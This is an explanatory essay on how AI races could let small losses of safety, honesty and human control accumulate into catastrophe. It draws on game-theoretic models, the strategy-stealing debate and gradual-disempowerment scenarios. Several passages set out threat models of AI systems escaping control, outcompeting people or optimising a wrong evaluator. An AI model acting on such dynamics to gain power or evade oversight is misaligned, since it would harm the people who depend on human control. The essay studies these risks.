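# How competition over advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through small, accumulating losses of value

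## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

In one account of how artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe, companies and states compete to build more capable AI, and each gives up a little of something people care about because a rival that gives it up would otherwise pull ahead. These losses add up until they are ruinous or irreversible. Most other accounts involve either a person who turns a powerful system against others or a system that escapes its makers' control, but this kind of catastrophe requires neither a malicious person nor a single decisive accident.

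What the competitors give up is often safety, but it could as well be honesty, privacy, equality or human control over important decisions. "Value", in this argument, means whatever is worth protecting in the outcome, as distinct from success in the competition itself. An AI race is competition in which developers or states gain from reaching more capable AI before their rivals do. The claim is then a chain of four links:

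1. Rivals gain from being ahead.
2. They can trade some value for speed or power.
3. Those who make the trade win ground from those who refuse.
4. The losses persist and accumulate until they amount to a catastrophe.

The first three links concern whether competition rewards giving up value. The fourth concerns whether the losses accumulate, and it needs separate support because a company that skimps on testing this year can, in principle, test properly next year.

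### A race between two companies

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains how competition can push AI companies to cut back on safety even when none of them wants to. A small example with made-up numbers shows the logic.

Two companies are building similar AI models and competing for 100 units of profit each year. Each company either tests its model fully or cuts testing short to release early. If both make the same choice, they split the profit equally. If only one cuts testing short, it reaches customers first and takes 80 units, leaving 20 for the other. Each company that cuts testing short also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that year, which would wipe out both companies' profits. The table gives each company's expected profit, which is its share multiplied by the chance that the year passes without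 disaster.

| | B tests fully | B cuts testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | A 50, B 50 (no risk) | A 18, B 72 (10% risk) |
| A cuts testing | A 72, B 18 (10% risk) | A 40, B 40 (20% risk) |

If B tests, A gets 50 by testing and 72 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 18 by testing and 40 by cutting. A therefore does better by cutting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut and get 40 each, when they could have had 50 each by testing. This outcome is the only equilibrium in the table, meaning the only set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing its own alone. Both companies would sign an enforceable agreement to test. Competition that leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would is a negative-sum dynamic. Askell and colleagues add that when everyone cuts, the companies hold roughly the same positions in the race as if everyone had tested,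 but their systems are riskier.

A forgoes 22 units by testing, whatever B chooses. This is a simple case of what AI researchers call an alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of making an AI system safe and faithful to intended goals. In practice, this tax has many parts. Askell and colleagues list data curation, testing, research into social effects, the loss of a first-mover advantage, and lost revenue from products a company declines to build (their example is a facial recognition system that might undermine civil liberties).

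When A alone cuts, A gains 22 and B loses 32. The table leaves out the public. If a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm to outsiders, A's decision adds 100 units of expected harm to them, and A has no commercial reason to care. Economists call this an externality, a harm that an actor's choice imposes on others and that the actor does not count. Externalities separate a harmful race from a healthy one. A price war traps firms in much the same way, but it is mostly good for the public because customers gain what the firms lose. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which have plenty of reason to hurry, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies pay for much of the harm they cause.

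The last concept is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. With both companies cutting, it is 20 percent a year, and the chance of getting through five such years without a disaster is about one in three. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that the hazard rate depends on how far the most capable model is ahead of safety work. On that assumption, halting development does not remove the danger at once, because models that are already too far ahead still pose a risk until safety work catches up.

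How much of this carries over to real companies depends on the numbers. If early release won 55 units instead of 80, cutting alone would bring an expected 49.5, slightly less than testing, and neither company would cut. Nor would they if each cut added 40 percentage points of risk, because they would then be gambling with too much of their own profit. The trap needs a large prize and a danger small enough to be worth running. Askell and colleagues are frank that the prize may be missing. Late entrants can free-ride on the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars of business think that coming late is often the better position. They offer their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. (A one-year table also leaves out the chance for companies that meet every year to reward restraint and punish its absence.)

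### From safety to any value

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist and founding director of the Centre for the Governance of AI who later joined Google DeepMind, pointed out in 2020 that this reasoning applies to other human values as well as safety. Intense competition pushes decision makers to cut corners on safety when it reduces performance, and gives them a reason to sacrifice any other value that does the same. Dafoe argued that in the long run this could lead to the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AIs that lock in bad values. Dafoe calls this process value erosion, and *AI Governance* (2022) describes it more fully.

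The definition combines two mechanisms that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates. Conscientious actors may lower their standards to keep up, or they may keep their standards and shrink while less scrupulous rivals grow. The second process is selection, in which the types that survive and expand best gain share, whether or not anyone intends it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies selection to the AI systems themselves, where many developers make many systems with different features and competition determines which features become common. Persuading a company's leaders to behave better helps against the lowering of standards, but it does little against selection if the company then loses its customers.

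Dafoe's generalisation covers only the part of a value that does not already help a competitor win. Where buyers can see how safe a product is and will pay for safety, it is part of performance and competition rewards it. The contemporary examples in Dafoe's chapter (competitive markets, privacy and relative equality) are only suggestive. People have often given up privacy for a cheaper service, but it is hard to say how much rivalry between firms is to blame. The chapter also cites talking points that Mark Zuckerberg prepared for a hearing in Congress, which included the claim that breaking up Facebook would "strengthen Chinese companies". This shows that firms find the argument from competition useful, but not whether it was true in that case.

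Dafoe has a better example to support the claim that those who refuse a trade lose ground. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Dafoe described how Japan's Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had forgotten how. The arrangement lasted roughly two centuries. Then in 1853 an American fleet of steamships arrived and demonstrated its cannon, and after about fifteen years of upheaval Japan set about modernising as fast as it could. Historians have an old saying that technology merely opens a door, to which Dafoe replies that military and economic competition "forces us through". The story supports that, but Japan held out for two centuries as an island that few rivals could reach, so the pressure on those who refuse evidently depends on how close the competition is.

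### Two endings

The chain can end in two ways that are easy to confuse. In one, competition keeps the hazard rate high year after year until a disaster happens, such as a system that nobody can control or a war that automated weapons escalate faster than people can follow. In the other, institutions hand one function after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, and people eventually have no say in what happens, even though no single year contained a disaster.

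Different things accumulate in the two cases. In the race between the two companies it is exposure to risk. A world that has survived four years of skimped testing may have lost nothing at all, and if the companies fixed their models and went back to full testing, the danger would pass. In the gradual case the damage itself builds up, and stopping does not bring back what is gone. (How quickly small losses compound is a question of arithmetic, with its own assumptions.)

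The usual threshold for a sudden ending is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential. The philosopher Toby Ord reserves the word "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", rather than a series of smaller events that are terrible in total. By that definition, a gradual ending is not a catastrophe, however bad it gets. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, thinks this "decisive" hypothesis overlooks an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse that nobody can reverse. Her scenario combines the gradual and sudden endings, since the damage builds slowly and raises the risk, but the collapse still comes at a particular moment.

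In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a catastrophe that needs no final shock. They consider humanity disempowered once people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and this is an existential catastrophe because it is permanent. In the harsh form, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Anyone would call that a catastrophe. In the mild form, people stay prosperous while the economy comes to serve purposes unrelated to them. Kulveit and colleagues count this too as an enormous loss of human potential, but that is a value judgement, and a reader who cares mainly about living standards could reasonably reject it.

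Whether the losses would last is also more open to dispute in the gradual case. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse, as if a society would slide towards ruin without organising against it. The objection is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion, and that states funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to citizens. This gives reason to expect resistance to weaken but doesn't show that it would fail. Dafoe thinks a slow process would give people more time to observe the problem and coordinate, but less of a shock to make them do it.

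### Why advanced AI might be different

Three features of advanced AI might change the effects of competition between firms and states, which has gone on for centuries while most people have come to live better than their ancestors did. First, AI could increase the advantage of being ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a toy calculation in which two economies grow along the same accelerating curve, with one a single period ahead. The leader is about 20 times larger at the end of the first period and about 150 times larger at the end of the second. Second, AI could speed up each round of competition. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judges it more likely than not that, once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress will happen within a decade unless the world agrees to slow down. Laws and institutions would have to keep pace. Third,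 AI could replace human labour. Dafoe suspects that people gained from the industrial era because machines made their labour more valuable and because states needed educated, willing citizens; the arrival of farming, by contrast, did not obviously improve anyone's life. Labour has received about 60 percent of national income in the United States for over a century, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as a sign of how much the economy still depends on people. If AI replaced most of that labour, the economy would no longer depend on them in this way. Competition among AI systems might not protect people either. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), such competition raises the share that humans receive for cooperating, but the value of their cooperation falls to zero as the AIs stop needing them, however many AIs there are.

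### What each kind of evidence can test

Philosophical arguments and formal models of races can show that cutting corners helps competitors get ahead, if we assume a prize for leading and a trade-off between value and speed. They cannot show that AI companies face that prize or that trade-off. Experiments in which people or AI models compete examine behaviour more directly, by testing whether players give up value and whether those who do come out ahead. But the experimenter sets the prize, and so assumes that being ahead is beneficial.

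The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence on whether companies in this industry benefit from being ahead and which safeguards they will give up to move faster. But a few years of evidence cannot establish that a loss is permanent. Older industries have longer records, which can show whether standards worn down by competition ever recovered, and what restored them. However, those industries depended on human workers throughout, and advanced AI might end that dependence. For accumulation itself, there are calculations and scenarios. The calculations turn an assumed loss per round into a total. The scenarios describe how one loss might contribute to the next, and they depend heavily on which kinds of resistance they include.

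## Philosophical arguments on whether competition rewards giving up value

The idea that competition rewards giving up value is older than the race between AI companies. Philosophers and economists developed it mostly by imagining a distant future of digital minds and colonies around other stars, because competition there could continue long enough to have its full effect and no existing law would limit it.

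### Agents that spend only on growth

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against the view that evolution tends towards higher and better forms of life. He describes two futures in which evolution keeps producing complex, intelligent organisation while everything people care about disappears. In one, people have copied their minds into computers and find it cheaper to replace parts of those minds with standard modules from specialist suppliers. Eventually what remains does useful work but no longer experiences anything. In the other, minds stay conscious but give up play, hobbies and leisure, because minds that only work earn more and can afford more copies of themselves.

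In both stories, some agents devote part of their resources to what makes life worth living, while others devote everything to growth. The first group falls behind if the enjoyable things contribute nothing to growth. Bostrom considers the possibility that they do contribute, since music, humour and art may have evolved partly as hard-to-fake displays of ability, and such displays might stay useful. He doubts this would last, because future minds could prove their abilities using fewer resources, for instance by letting others inspect them.

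Individuals can't fix this by keeping their hobbies, because they then lose ground to pure growth-seekers. A country that taxes pure growth-seekers and subsidises everyone else likewise loses ground to neighbours that don't. Bostrom concludes that under these conditions only global coordination could stop the growth-seekers from winning. By this he means a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which could be anything from a democratic world government to a dictatorship.

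Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, proposed a thought experiment in 2012 that makes the argument easier to test. Two civilisations start expanding into empty space at the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each begins with 100 star systems, and that a system putting all its output into expansion settles one more system every century. The Eudaimonians use a fifth of their output for good lives, so they grow by 80 percent a century while the Locusts double. After six centuries, the Eudaimonians have about 3,400 systems and the Locusts 6,400. After fifty centuries, the Eudaimonians hold about half a percent of all settled systems.

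The Eudaimonians' territory has grown the whole time, even as their share has fallen. Bostrom distinguishes a type that loses share from one that shrinks in absolute terms, and only the second is clearly a disaster for its members. The Locusts can make the Eudaimonians shrink only if they can take what the Eudaimonians already hold or claim what the Eudaimonians would have needed later.

### Selection at a frontier

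Six years before Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) while assuming much less about what anyone wants at the start. He modelled colonists who launch "seeds" from one oasis, such as a star, to the next. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each belongs to whoever lands first.

Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then founds N/A new colonies on average. This ratio can't stay above one at the leading edge, because colonists with seeds to spare can give up the surplus to spread faster, by launching a little sooner or aiming a little further. The descendants of those who do so become the new leading edge. This continues until N/A falls to one and the edge is moving as fast as it can without dying out.

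In Hanson's model of space colonization, the colonists in front end up being those whose preferences keep them there, whatever the first colonists cared about. Hanson compares the outcome to a wildfire that consumes the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry ignore any resource that takes too long to exploit, so the waste is not total. Hanson suggests that such a wave of colonists could have passed our solar system and left it alone. When the computer scientist Wei Dai asked in 1998 whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that answering the question would take a model.

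The result depends on selection acting over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, and that settlement over long distances would involve few generations, so competitive pressure might lead to different strategies. *Relativistic Colonization* reports an argument that a single solar system has enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. If that is right, the Eudaimonians and the Locusts could each launch nearly all their intergalactic probes from home, and neither would have much opportunity to evolve between galaxies, though the probes would still multiply inside each one.

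### What has protected value so far

In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) asks why so much value survives if competition erodes it. He uses "Moloch", the name of an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for traps like the one that caught the two AI companies, but in which the value lost can be any value, not just safety.

Alexander thinks four things have kept such traps from taking full effect. Sometimes resources are so plentiful that nobody has to compete hard. Physical limits also help, because even a slave owner who cares only about profit gets less work from slaves who are deprived of food and sleep. In markets and elections, competitors win partly by giving people what they want. People also coordinate through governments, contracts and customs.

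His distinctive claim is that technology weakens these protections. Machines don't need sleep, so the owner no longer has a reason to allow rest. Workers replaced by machines also lose much of their influence as customers. Technology might improve coordination by making it easier to find allies and organise, but it also gives people new ways to escape rules. In the Locust example, the Eudaimonians' citizens may have been safe for centuries only because their labour was useful for building ships, and they could lose that protection even if no one in either civilisation became crueller.

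An authoritarian state might isolate itself from competition, but Alexander expects that unconstrained foreign rivals would outcompete it. He puts his hope in a "Gardener", a superintelligent AI dedicated to human values and powerful enough to keep competition in check everywhere. This AI would be a form of Bostrom's singleton.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander's pessimism depends on an apparent assumption that people are 100 percent selfish, and that his conclusion would change if they were only 95 percent selfish. This is a good objection when the players stay the same, because a few people willing to accept some loss to punish cheats can keep an agreement alive. It is weaker when competition selects among players, because the 5 percent puts them at a disadvantage against a wholly selfish rival. Generous players then have to use their generosity to restrain the selfish,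 as well as to behave well themselves.

### What agreement can and cannot cure

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed these arguments in a July 2025 talk in San Francisco on whether goodness can compete. He spent much of the talk separating problems that earlier writers had treated as one.

Carlsmith thinks human workers will eventually be uncompetitive at almost everything, and that people who expect a lasting demand for human priests and poets have not faced this. But the labour can be separate from both the values that direct it and the things those values protect. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. In the same way, AI systems might do all the work while human values direct them. The Eudaimonians could send out machines as fast as any Locust machine and still fill the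 new star systems with happy people.

This requires AI systems that reliably pursue what their owners want, which is the problem of the alignment tax. Carlsmith supposes that engineers have reduced that tax to zero and asks what would still put good values at a disadvantage. Some of the disadvantage may come from the values themselves. For example, a group that refuses to lie is at a disadvantage however well its AI systems follow instructions. He considers this the cleanest way to state the worry behind *Gradual Disempowerment*.

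He then distinguishes a negative-sum dynamic from a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy and so suffer no lasting disadvantage. Suppose the Eudaimonians' rivals, instead of Locusts, are a civilisation that wants to fill star systems with paperclips. The two split 10,000 systems equally, and each burns nine-tenths of every system for extra speed. Each ends up with 5,000 depleted systems, worth 500 intact ones. If both had gone slower, each would have had 5,000 intact systems, so both would sign an enforceable agreement to slow down even though they want completely different things.

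The Locusts would gain nothing from an agreement to stop burning systems, because they have no later use for them. If the Eudaimonians hold back, they leave more for the Locusts to take. The Locusts might still accept a border if fighting slowed them down, so some bargains could survive. Carlsmith thinks that *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate these cases well enough. He is fairly hopeful about negative-sum dynamics, since every party wants a way out and better technology may make commitments easier to trust.

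Carlsmith classifies Hanson's burning of the cosmic commons as a negative-sum dynamic, which fits the first generation, who might all prefer a slower race, but not the colonists whom selection eventually produces. Those colonists value staying at the edge, so an agreement to slow down would sacrifice what they care about most. An agreement that would have solved the problem early in the race can therefore fail later. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era", which suggests that the timing of an agreement is important.

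### The case that good values can keep up

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano starts from a world in which humans control 99 percent of resources and AI systems with other goals control 1 percent. Building on an argument by Jessica Taylor about games in which the total to be won is fixed, he divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI systems do, then by symmetry each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI systems. Humans as a whole should therefore expect to keep 99 percent.

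The symmetry holds because influence is useful for almost any purpose, and the steps to gaining it, such as earning money, building defences and acquiring technology, look much the same whatever someone ultimately wants. By this argument, the Eudaimonians should do exactly what the Locusts do, and because the two civilisations start level, they should expect to finish level.

Shulman's reply to the fear of Locusts is that patient Eudaimonians, who want good lives, can expand first and spend on those lives later. In the made-up example, they double every century alongside the Locusts and hold about 5,000 of the 10,000 systems when the empty space runs out, a little before the end of the sixth century. They then devote all 5,000 to good lives. If the systems last a billion years, the delay takes up less than a millionth of the available time. If they had spent a fifth on good lives from the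 start, they would have about 3,400 systems.

Even impatience would not necessarily eliminate the Eudaimonians if they acted on it only once. If they gave away half of their 100 systems on the first day and copied the Locusts from then on, they would start with 50 systems against the Locusts' 100 and keep a third of the total however long the expansion went on. Bostrom's argument works only if the loss recurs in every round and the rounds never end.

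Bostrom is right about agents who must sacrifice some competitiveness to act on their values, but Shulman is right that this doesn't apply to agents who can wait until they have won. Whether an agent in an AI race can wait depends on the value in question. A company that means to give its profits to charity can do so after it wins. But it has to test a model before the model can do damage, and citizens who hand over control in order to win may be unable to take it back. Safety and human control are therefore among the values to which Shulman's argument applies least. Patience is also harder for voters and shareholders, who won't live to see results six centuries away, than for an imaginary civilisation.

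### Where copying fails

Carlsmith's list of ways in which strategy-stealing might fail begins with pure growth-seekers, or locusts. Suppose that burning an entire system gets a ship to the next one 1 percent sooner. Locusts will always burn it. Eudaimonians who copy them arrive just as soon but have burned everything they had, while those who refuse arrive later. How much this matters depends on unsettled physics. If ships soon reach a speed that extra fuel barely improves, then burning the system gains almost nothing and Shulman's patient settlers lose very little by waiting. If the first to arrive always keeps the system, even a small gain in speed might decide who gets it.

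Moral constraints are a more familiar weakness. The Locusts can sign a treaty and break it when that benefits them, while Eudaimonians who refuse to lie cannot. A reputation for honesty helps in a long relationship, so the disadvantage is probably smaller than it looks, but it would be worst in a conflict that a single betrayal could decide. The winning strategy may also be harmful in itself. If the fastest way to settle a system is to work its inhabitants in misery, Eudaimonians who copy that strategy would create the misery they set out to prevent. Carlsmith is wary of taking reassurance from the record of liberal societies, because a century or so of competing well is little evidence about all the political arrangements that might be possible.

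Agents with good values may also have something fragile to protect. If the Eudaimonians care about biological humans, they need habitats with air and food, which the Locusts can threaten or hold hostage, while the Locusts have nothing comparable to lose. Persuasion could also favor one side if some values are easier to talk people into than others, although bad values would not necessarily be the more persuasive ones.

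Carelessness about value drift, the gradual change of goals as minds copy, modify and replace themselves, is another competitive advantage. Eudaimonians who want their descendants to remain Eudaimonian have to check each generation and correct mistakes, so they cannot postpone this work until the expansion is over. Locusts who don't mind what their successors want can skip it. Agents who never ask whether their plans cause suffering also move faster than agents who do, even if the answer would horrify them.

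Carlsmith admits that he gets to choose the opponent in each case. A ruthless empire that also has citizens to protect gains nothing from the Eudaimonians' fragility, and one that is terrified of disloyal heirs must devote resources to its own checks. It would be astonishing if strategy-stealing held against every possible set of values. In practice, it matters whether the values with an edge ever appear and gain a foothold. Carlsmith sees a pressure in that direction, because agents who come to value power or growth for its own sake may do better than those who treat it as a means. The pressure may also act on AI systems, through natural selection. But a strategy that wins in one setting may fail when the setting changes, just as a shark that beats a gorilla in water loses to it on land.

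### What could end the competition

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi looks for conditions under which competitive pressures would stop mattering. He defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but an acre of farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over land. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming.

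Three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many independent actors, or a defensive advantage so great that groups can ignore their competitors. Assadi uses them to calculate a lower bound on the probability of such a future. He multiplies the chance that no world government forms by the chance that strong coordination then fails too, and by the chance that defence is not strong enough when both have failed. If each safeguard has a 50 percent chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the lower bound is 12.5 percent. For it to fall below 1 percent, each would need a chance of nearly 80 percent.

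The bound assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are missing, and Assadi mentions facts that count against this. For instance, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably cost them economically. He answers that the present may be unusual, because people are far richer than subsistence requires and technology changes too quickly for selection to settle on the best practices for any one level of it, but both of these could end. The bound also covers only the chance of an unchosen future, which Assadi deliberately does not define as a bad one, so estimating the chance of a catastrophe requires multiplying by the chance that the unchosen future is terrible.

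Assadi gives some encouraging examples of coordination without a world government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey stopped overfishing by drawing lots for numbered spots and moving along one place each day, and they policed the system themselves. Rival states find coordination harder because they hide information and can't guarantee that they will keep their promises. Two countries may agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and still fail to divide the disputed territory accordingly, because the likely winner could use its larger share to make new demands. Money held in escrow might help, as might robots that both sides build to enforce the deal.

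Shared machinery can be secretly rigged. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament that asked entrants to write inspection software that looked honest but cheated. The winning program could pass off an object with very little fissile material as a warhead. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi replies that if those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as hard for them to understand as our brains are for us.

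Coordination would be easier if people came to want the same things. Greater wealth might make people less inclined to fight over what remains, and better evidence might settle disputes that look moral but are about facts. People might also converge on moral truths, if there are any, or find that their values agree after enough reflection. Assadi treats all of these as possibilities. The effect of wealth depends on people caring less about each extra dollar as they get richer, and this feature of human psychology could change. Convergence among people would not solve the problem of the Locusts unless the Locusts came to share the same values.

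A defensive advantage would make agreement unnecessary. Before ships could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans kept their way of life without a treaty. Space might offer similar protection, because attackers have to cross enormous distances, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. With strong defences, the Eudaimonians who spent a fifth of their output from the beginning would keep their 3,400 systems permanently. Shulman's patient version also depends on strong defences, because without them it would never be safe to stop arming and start living well. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space would favour the defender.

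### The price of holding competition back

Carlsmith thinks the usual remedy for rivals like the Locusts is to stop them from arising, or from growing strong enough to matter. He finds this frightening because someone would have to watch every colony, including those of the Eudaimonians' own descendants, and suppress new kinds of minds before they became dangerous. He compares this to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. The controls might also fail, since selection happens at many levels and could continue within the institution meant to stop it.

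Such control may lead to a tyranny, or to a stagnant world with the vices of guilds and monopolies, where nobody is allowed to try anything new, rather than to the favourite version its advocates usually picture. Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable. It would have no freer neighbours to show its subjects, or its rulers, that a better life was possible, and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi therefore suspects that it is more promising to promote coordination among many states than to promote a world government.

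Whether the danger is worth accepting depends partly on how bad unrestrained competition would be. Bostrom's scenarios suggest that it would leave nothing of value, but Carlsmith is less sure. Locusts would need to be intelligent and keep learning in order to build spaceships and outwit rivals. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would be full of consciousness. Bostrom's story of the outsourced mind has the opposite outcome, and no one understands consciousness well enough to say which is right. A world of competing strategies might also be more varied than one filled with paperclips. Carlsmith has less hope for love, because competition may reward cooperation with the strong but gives no one a reason to be kind to the weak.

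He suggests that people might feel about such a world as they do about nature today, which some find magnificent and others horrifying. But he finds it plausible that unrestrained competition would be really bad, and he thinks that is reason enough not to simply let it happen. He thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint, at least on agents that want growth for its own sake, despite the risks of imposing it.

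## When small losses add up and when they do not

Giving up 1 percent of something can be trivial or ruinous, depending on whether the loss happens again, whether anyone repairs the damage, and whether those who accepted the loss keep gaining from it. Four simple processes show how much the total loss can vary. Their numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of anything in the real AI race.

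### Four kinds of accumulation

In the simplest case of repeated loss, each step removes a fixed share e of whatever value remains, so n steps leave (1 − e)^n of the original value. At 1 percent a step, about 61 percent remains after 50 steps, 37 percent after 100 and less than 1 percent after 500. A one-time loss does not compound this way. A society that gives up 10 percent of its privacy once still has 90 percent after 500 steps, while a society that loses 1 percent of what remains at each step has less than 90 percent after 11 steps.

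If people repair some of the damage at each step, the remaining value settles above zero. Let V be the remaining value, with 1 meaning that nothing is missing. Each step removes a share e of the remaining value, or eV, and repair restores a share r of the missing value, or r(1 − V). Value settles where these amounts are equal, at V = r/(r + e). With a 1 percent loss and a 3 percent repair, it settles at 75 percent, where each step removes 1 percent of 75 points and repair returns 3 percent of the missing 25, both 0.75 points. With the same loss, even a 0.1 percent repair rate leaves about 9 percent of the value, however long the competition lasts.

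Selection can remove value from the world without anyone lowering their standards. Suppose careless companies start with 1 percent of a market and grow 2 percent faster per round than careful ones. The ratio of careless to careful starts at 1 to 99 and rises by a factor of 1.02 each round, so the two are equal after about 232 rounds, when 1.02^n = 99. Starting a hundred times rarer only doubles the wait, to about 465 rounds. With the original 1 percent share, raising the advantage to 10 percent cuts the wait to 48 rounds. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) derives the general rule for a population whose environment has changed. When the better-adapted type is very rare, the expected wait is roughly the logarithm of one over its starting share, divided by its growth advantage.

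The last process is repeated risk. With a 1 percent chance of disaster at each step, the chance of getting through 100 steps is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, so the chance of a disaster is about 63 percent. The formula is the same as for repeated loss, but here only exposure to risk builds up. The overall chance of disaster depends heavily on whether the risk at each step stays constant. If safety work halved that risk after every ten steps, the overall chance would not exceed about 18 percent, however many steps there were.

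| What remains | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after a one-off loss of 1% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Value after a 1% loss at every step | 61% | 37% | under 1% |
| Value after a 1% loss and 3% repair at every step | 78% | 75% | 75% |
| Market share of careful companies, when careless ones grow 2% faster | 97% | 93% | under 1% |
| Chance of no disaster yet, at 1% risk per step | 61% | 37% | under 1% |

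Selection is the easiest of these to overlook. After 100 rounds, the careful companies still hold 93 percent of the market, and an observer could reasonably conclude that carelessness gives companies no advantage. Repeated loss, by contrast, is most visible in the early steps, when the most value remains.

### What compounding requires

The formulas suggest five conditions under which small losses become large ones:

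1. Losses persist from one round to the next.
2. Repair is slower than loss.
3. Giving up value brings an advantage in every round, and not only once.
4. There are many rounds.
5. The ability to notice and correct errors is itself among the things lost.

AI could make losses either more or less lasting. A company that dislikes how a new model behaves can often go back to the previous version, whereas a country can't do the same with a forgotten craft. But going back gets harder once other things depend on the new system. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that AI systems could become embedded in society and expand their influence in ways that people can't reverse. Keeping trained staff and a working manual alternative would preserve the option of going back, but a competitor might decline to pay for them.

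AI could also speed up both damage and repair, so the outcome depends on which speeds up more. In one of Lo and Zhao's models, an AI system generates variants of itself, an evaluator picks the best, and the system learns from that one. Generating more variants always speeds up improvement by the evaluator's measure. But if the evaluator measures the wrong thing, more variants only bring the system to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its scores keep rising. Real-world results can eventually correct the mistake, but this may be slow. Fast repair therefore needs independent evaluation that keeps up with development.

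Selection requires an advantage that recurs, unlike a one-off handicap. This difference is why Shulman's patient settlers lose so little by postponing the good life. Learning can remove a recurring advantage. Lo and Zhao find that when the worse-adapted type can learn from its environment and pass on what it learns, the better-adapted type's growth advantage shrinks and selection weakens. Companies can also learn by imitating their rivals. In an AI race, a careful company that copies a rival's shortcut stops losing customers, but then both companies take the shortcut after one round instead of 232. Imitation helps only if the careful company can match the rival's speed without making the same sacrifice. If it can't, a common rule that limits every competitor at once could remove the advantage.

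AI seems most likely to make a difference by fitting more rounds into a given time. At one round a year, 232 rounds would take more than two centuries, but at one a week they would take less than five years. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that natural selection and the spread of culture limit how fast living things adapt, whereas developers can retrain artificial agents, rewrite their software and pass information between them very quickly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) estimate that a cycle of training and deployment now takes three months to a year. At that pace, 232 rounds would take between 58 and 232 years.

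Shorter rounds don't automatically mean faster selection. A company that grows 2 percent faster per year has an advantage of only about 0.04 percent per week, so it still needs 232 years if we count in weeks. AI speeds up selection only if the advantage per round doesn't shrink along with the rounds. That could happen, for example, if customers switched suppliers every week and cared about small differences.

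Losses can compound even while errors can still be corrected, but losing the ability to correct them can keep a decline from levelling off. Suppose competition also weakens the institutions that make repairs, so that the repair rate is 3 percent multiplied by the share of value remaining. With a 1 percent loss per step, value settles at two-thirds, compared with three-quarters under a fixed 3 percent repair rate. If the loss rises to 3 percent, value would still settle at a half under the fixed rate, but it falls towards zero under the weakening one.

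Lo and Zhao describe one way to lose this ability. In their model, some people check whether AI systems are helpful, which puts them at a disadvantage, and direct support to the helpful ones. If everyone benefits equally from the better behaviour that results, checkers do worse than people who never check, and checking dies out. If checkers keep some extra benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only when enough people already do it. These habits spread through human reproduction in the model, so at a 2 percent disadvantage the change would take thousands of years. Companies and customers can drop a habit much faster by imitating one another. They can also pay for checking jointly, through taxes or insurance, which the model leaves out.

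### The argument that AI will meet the conditions

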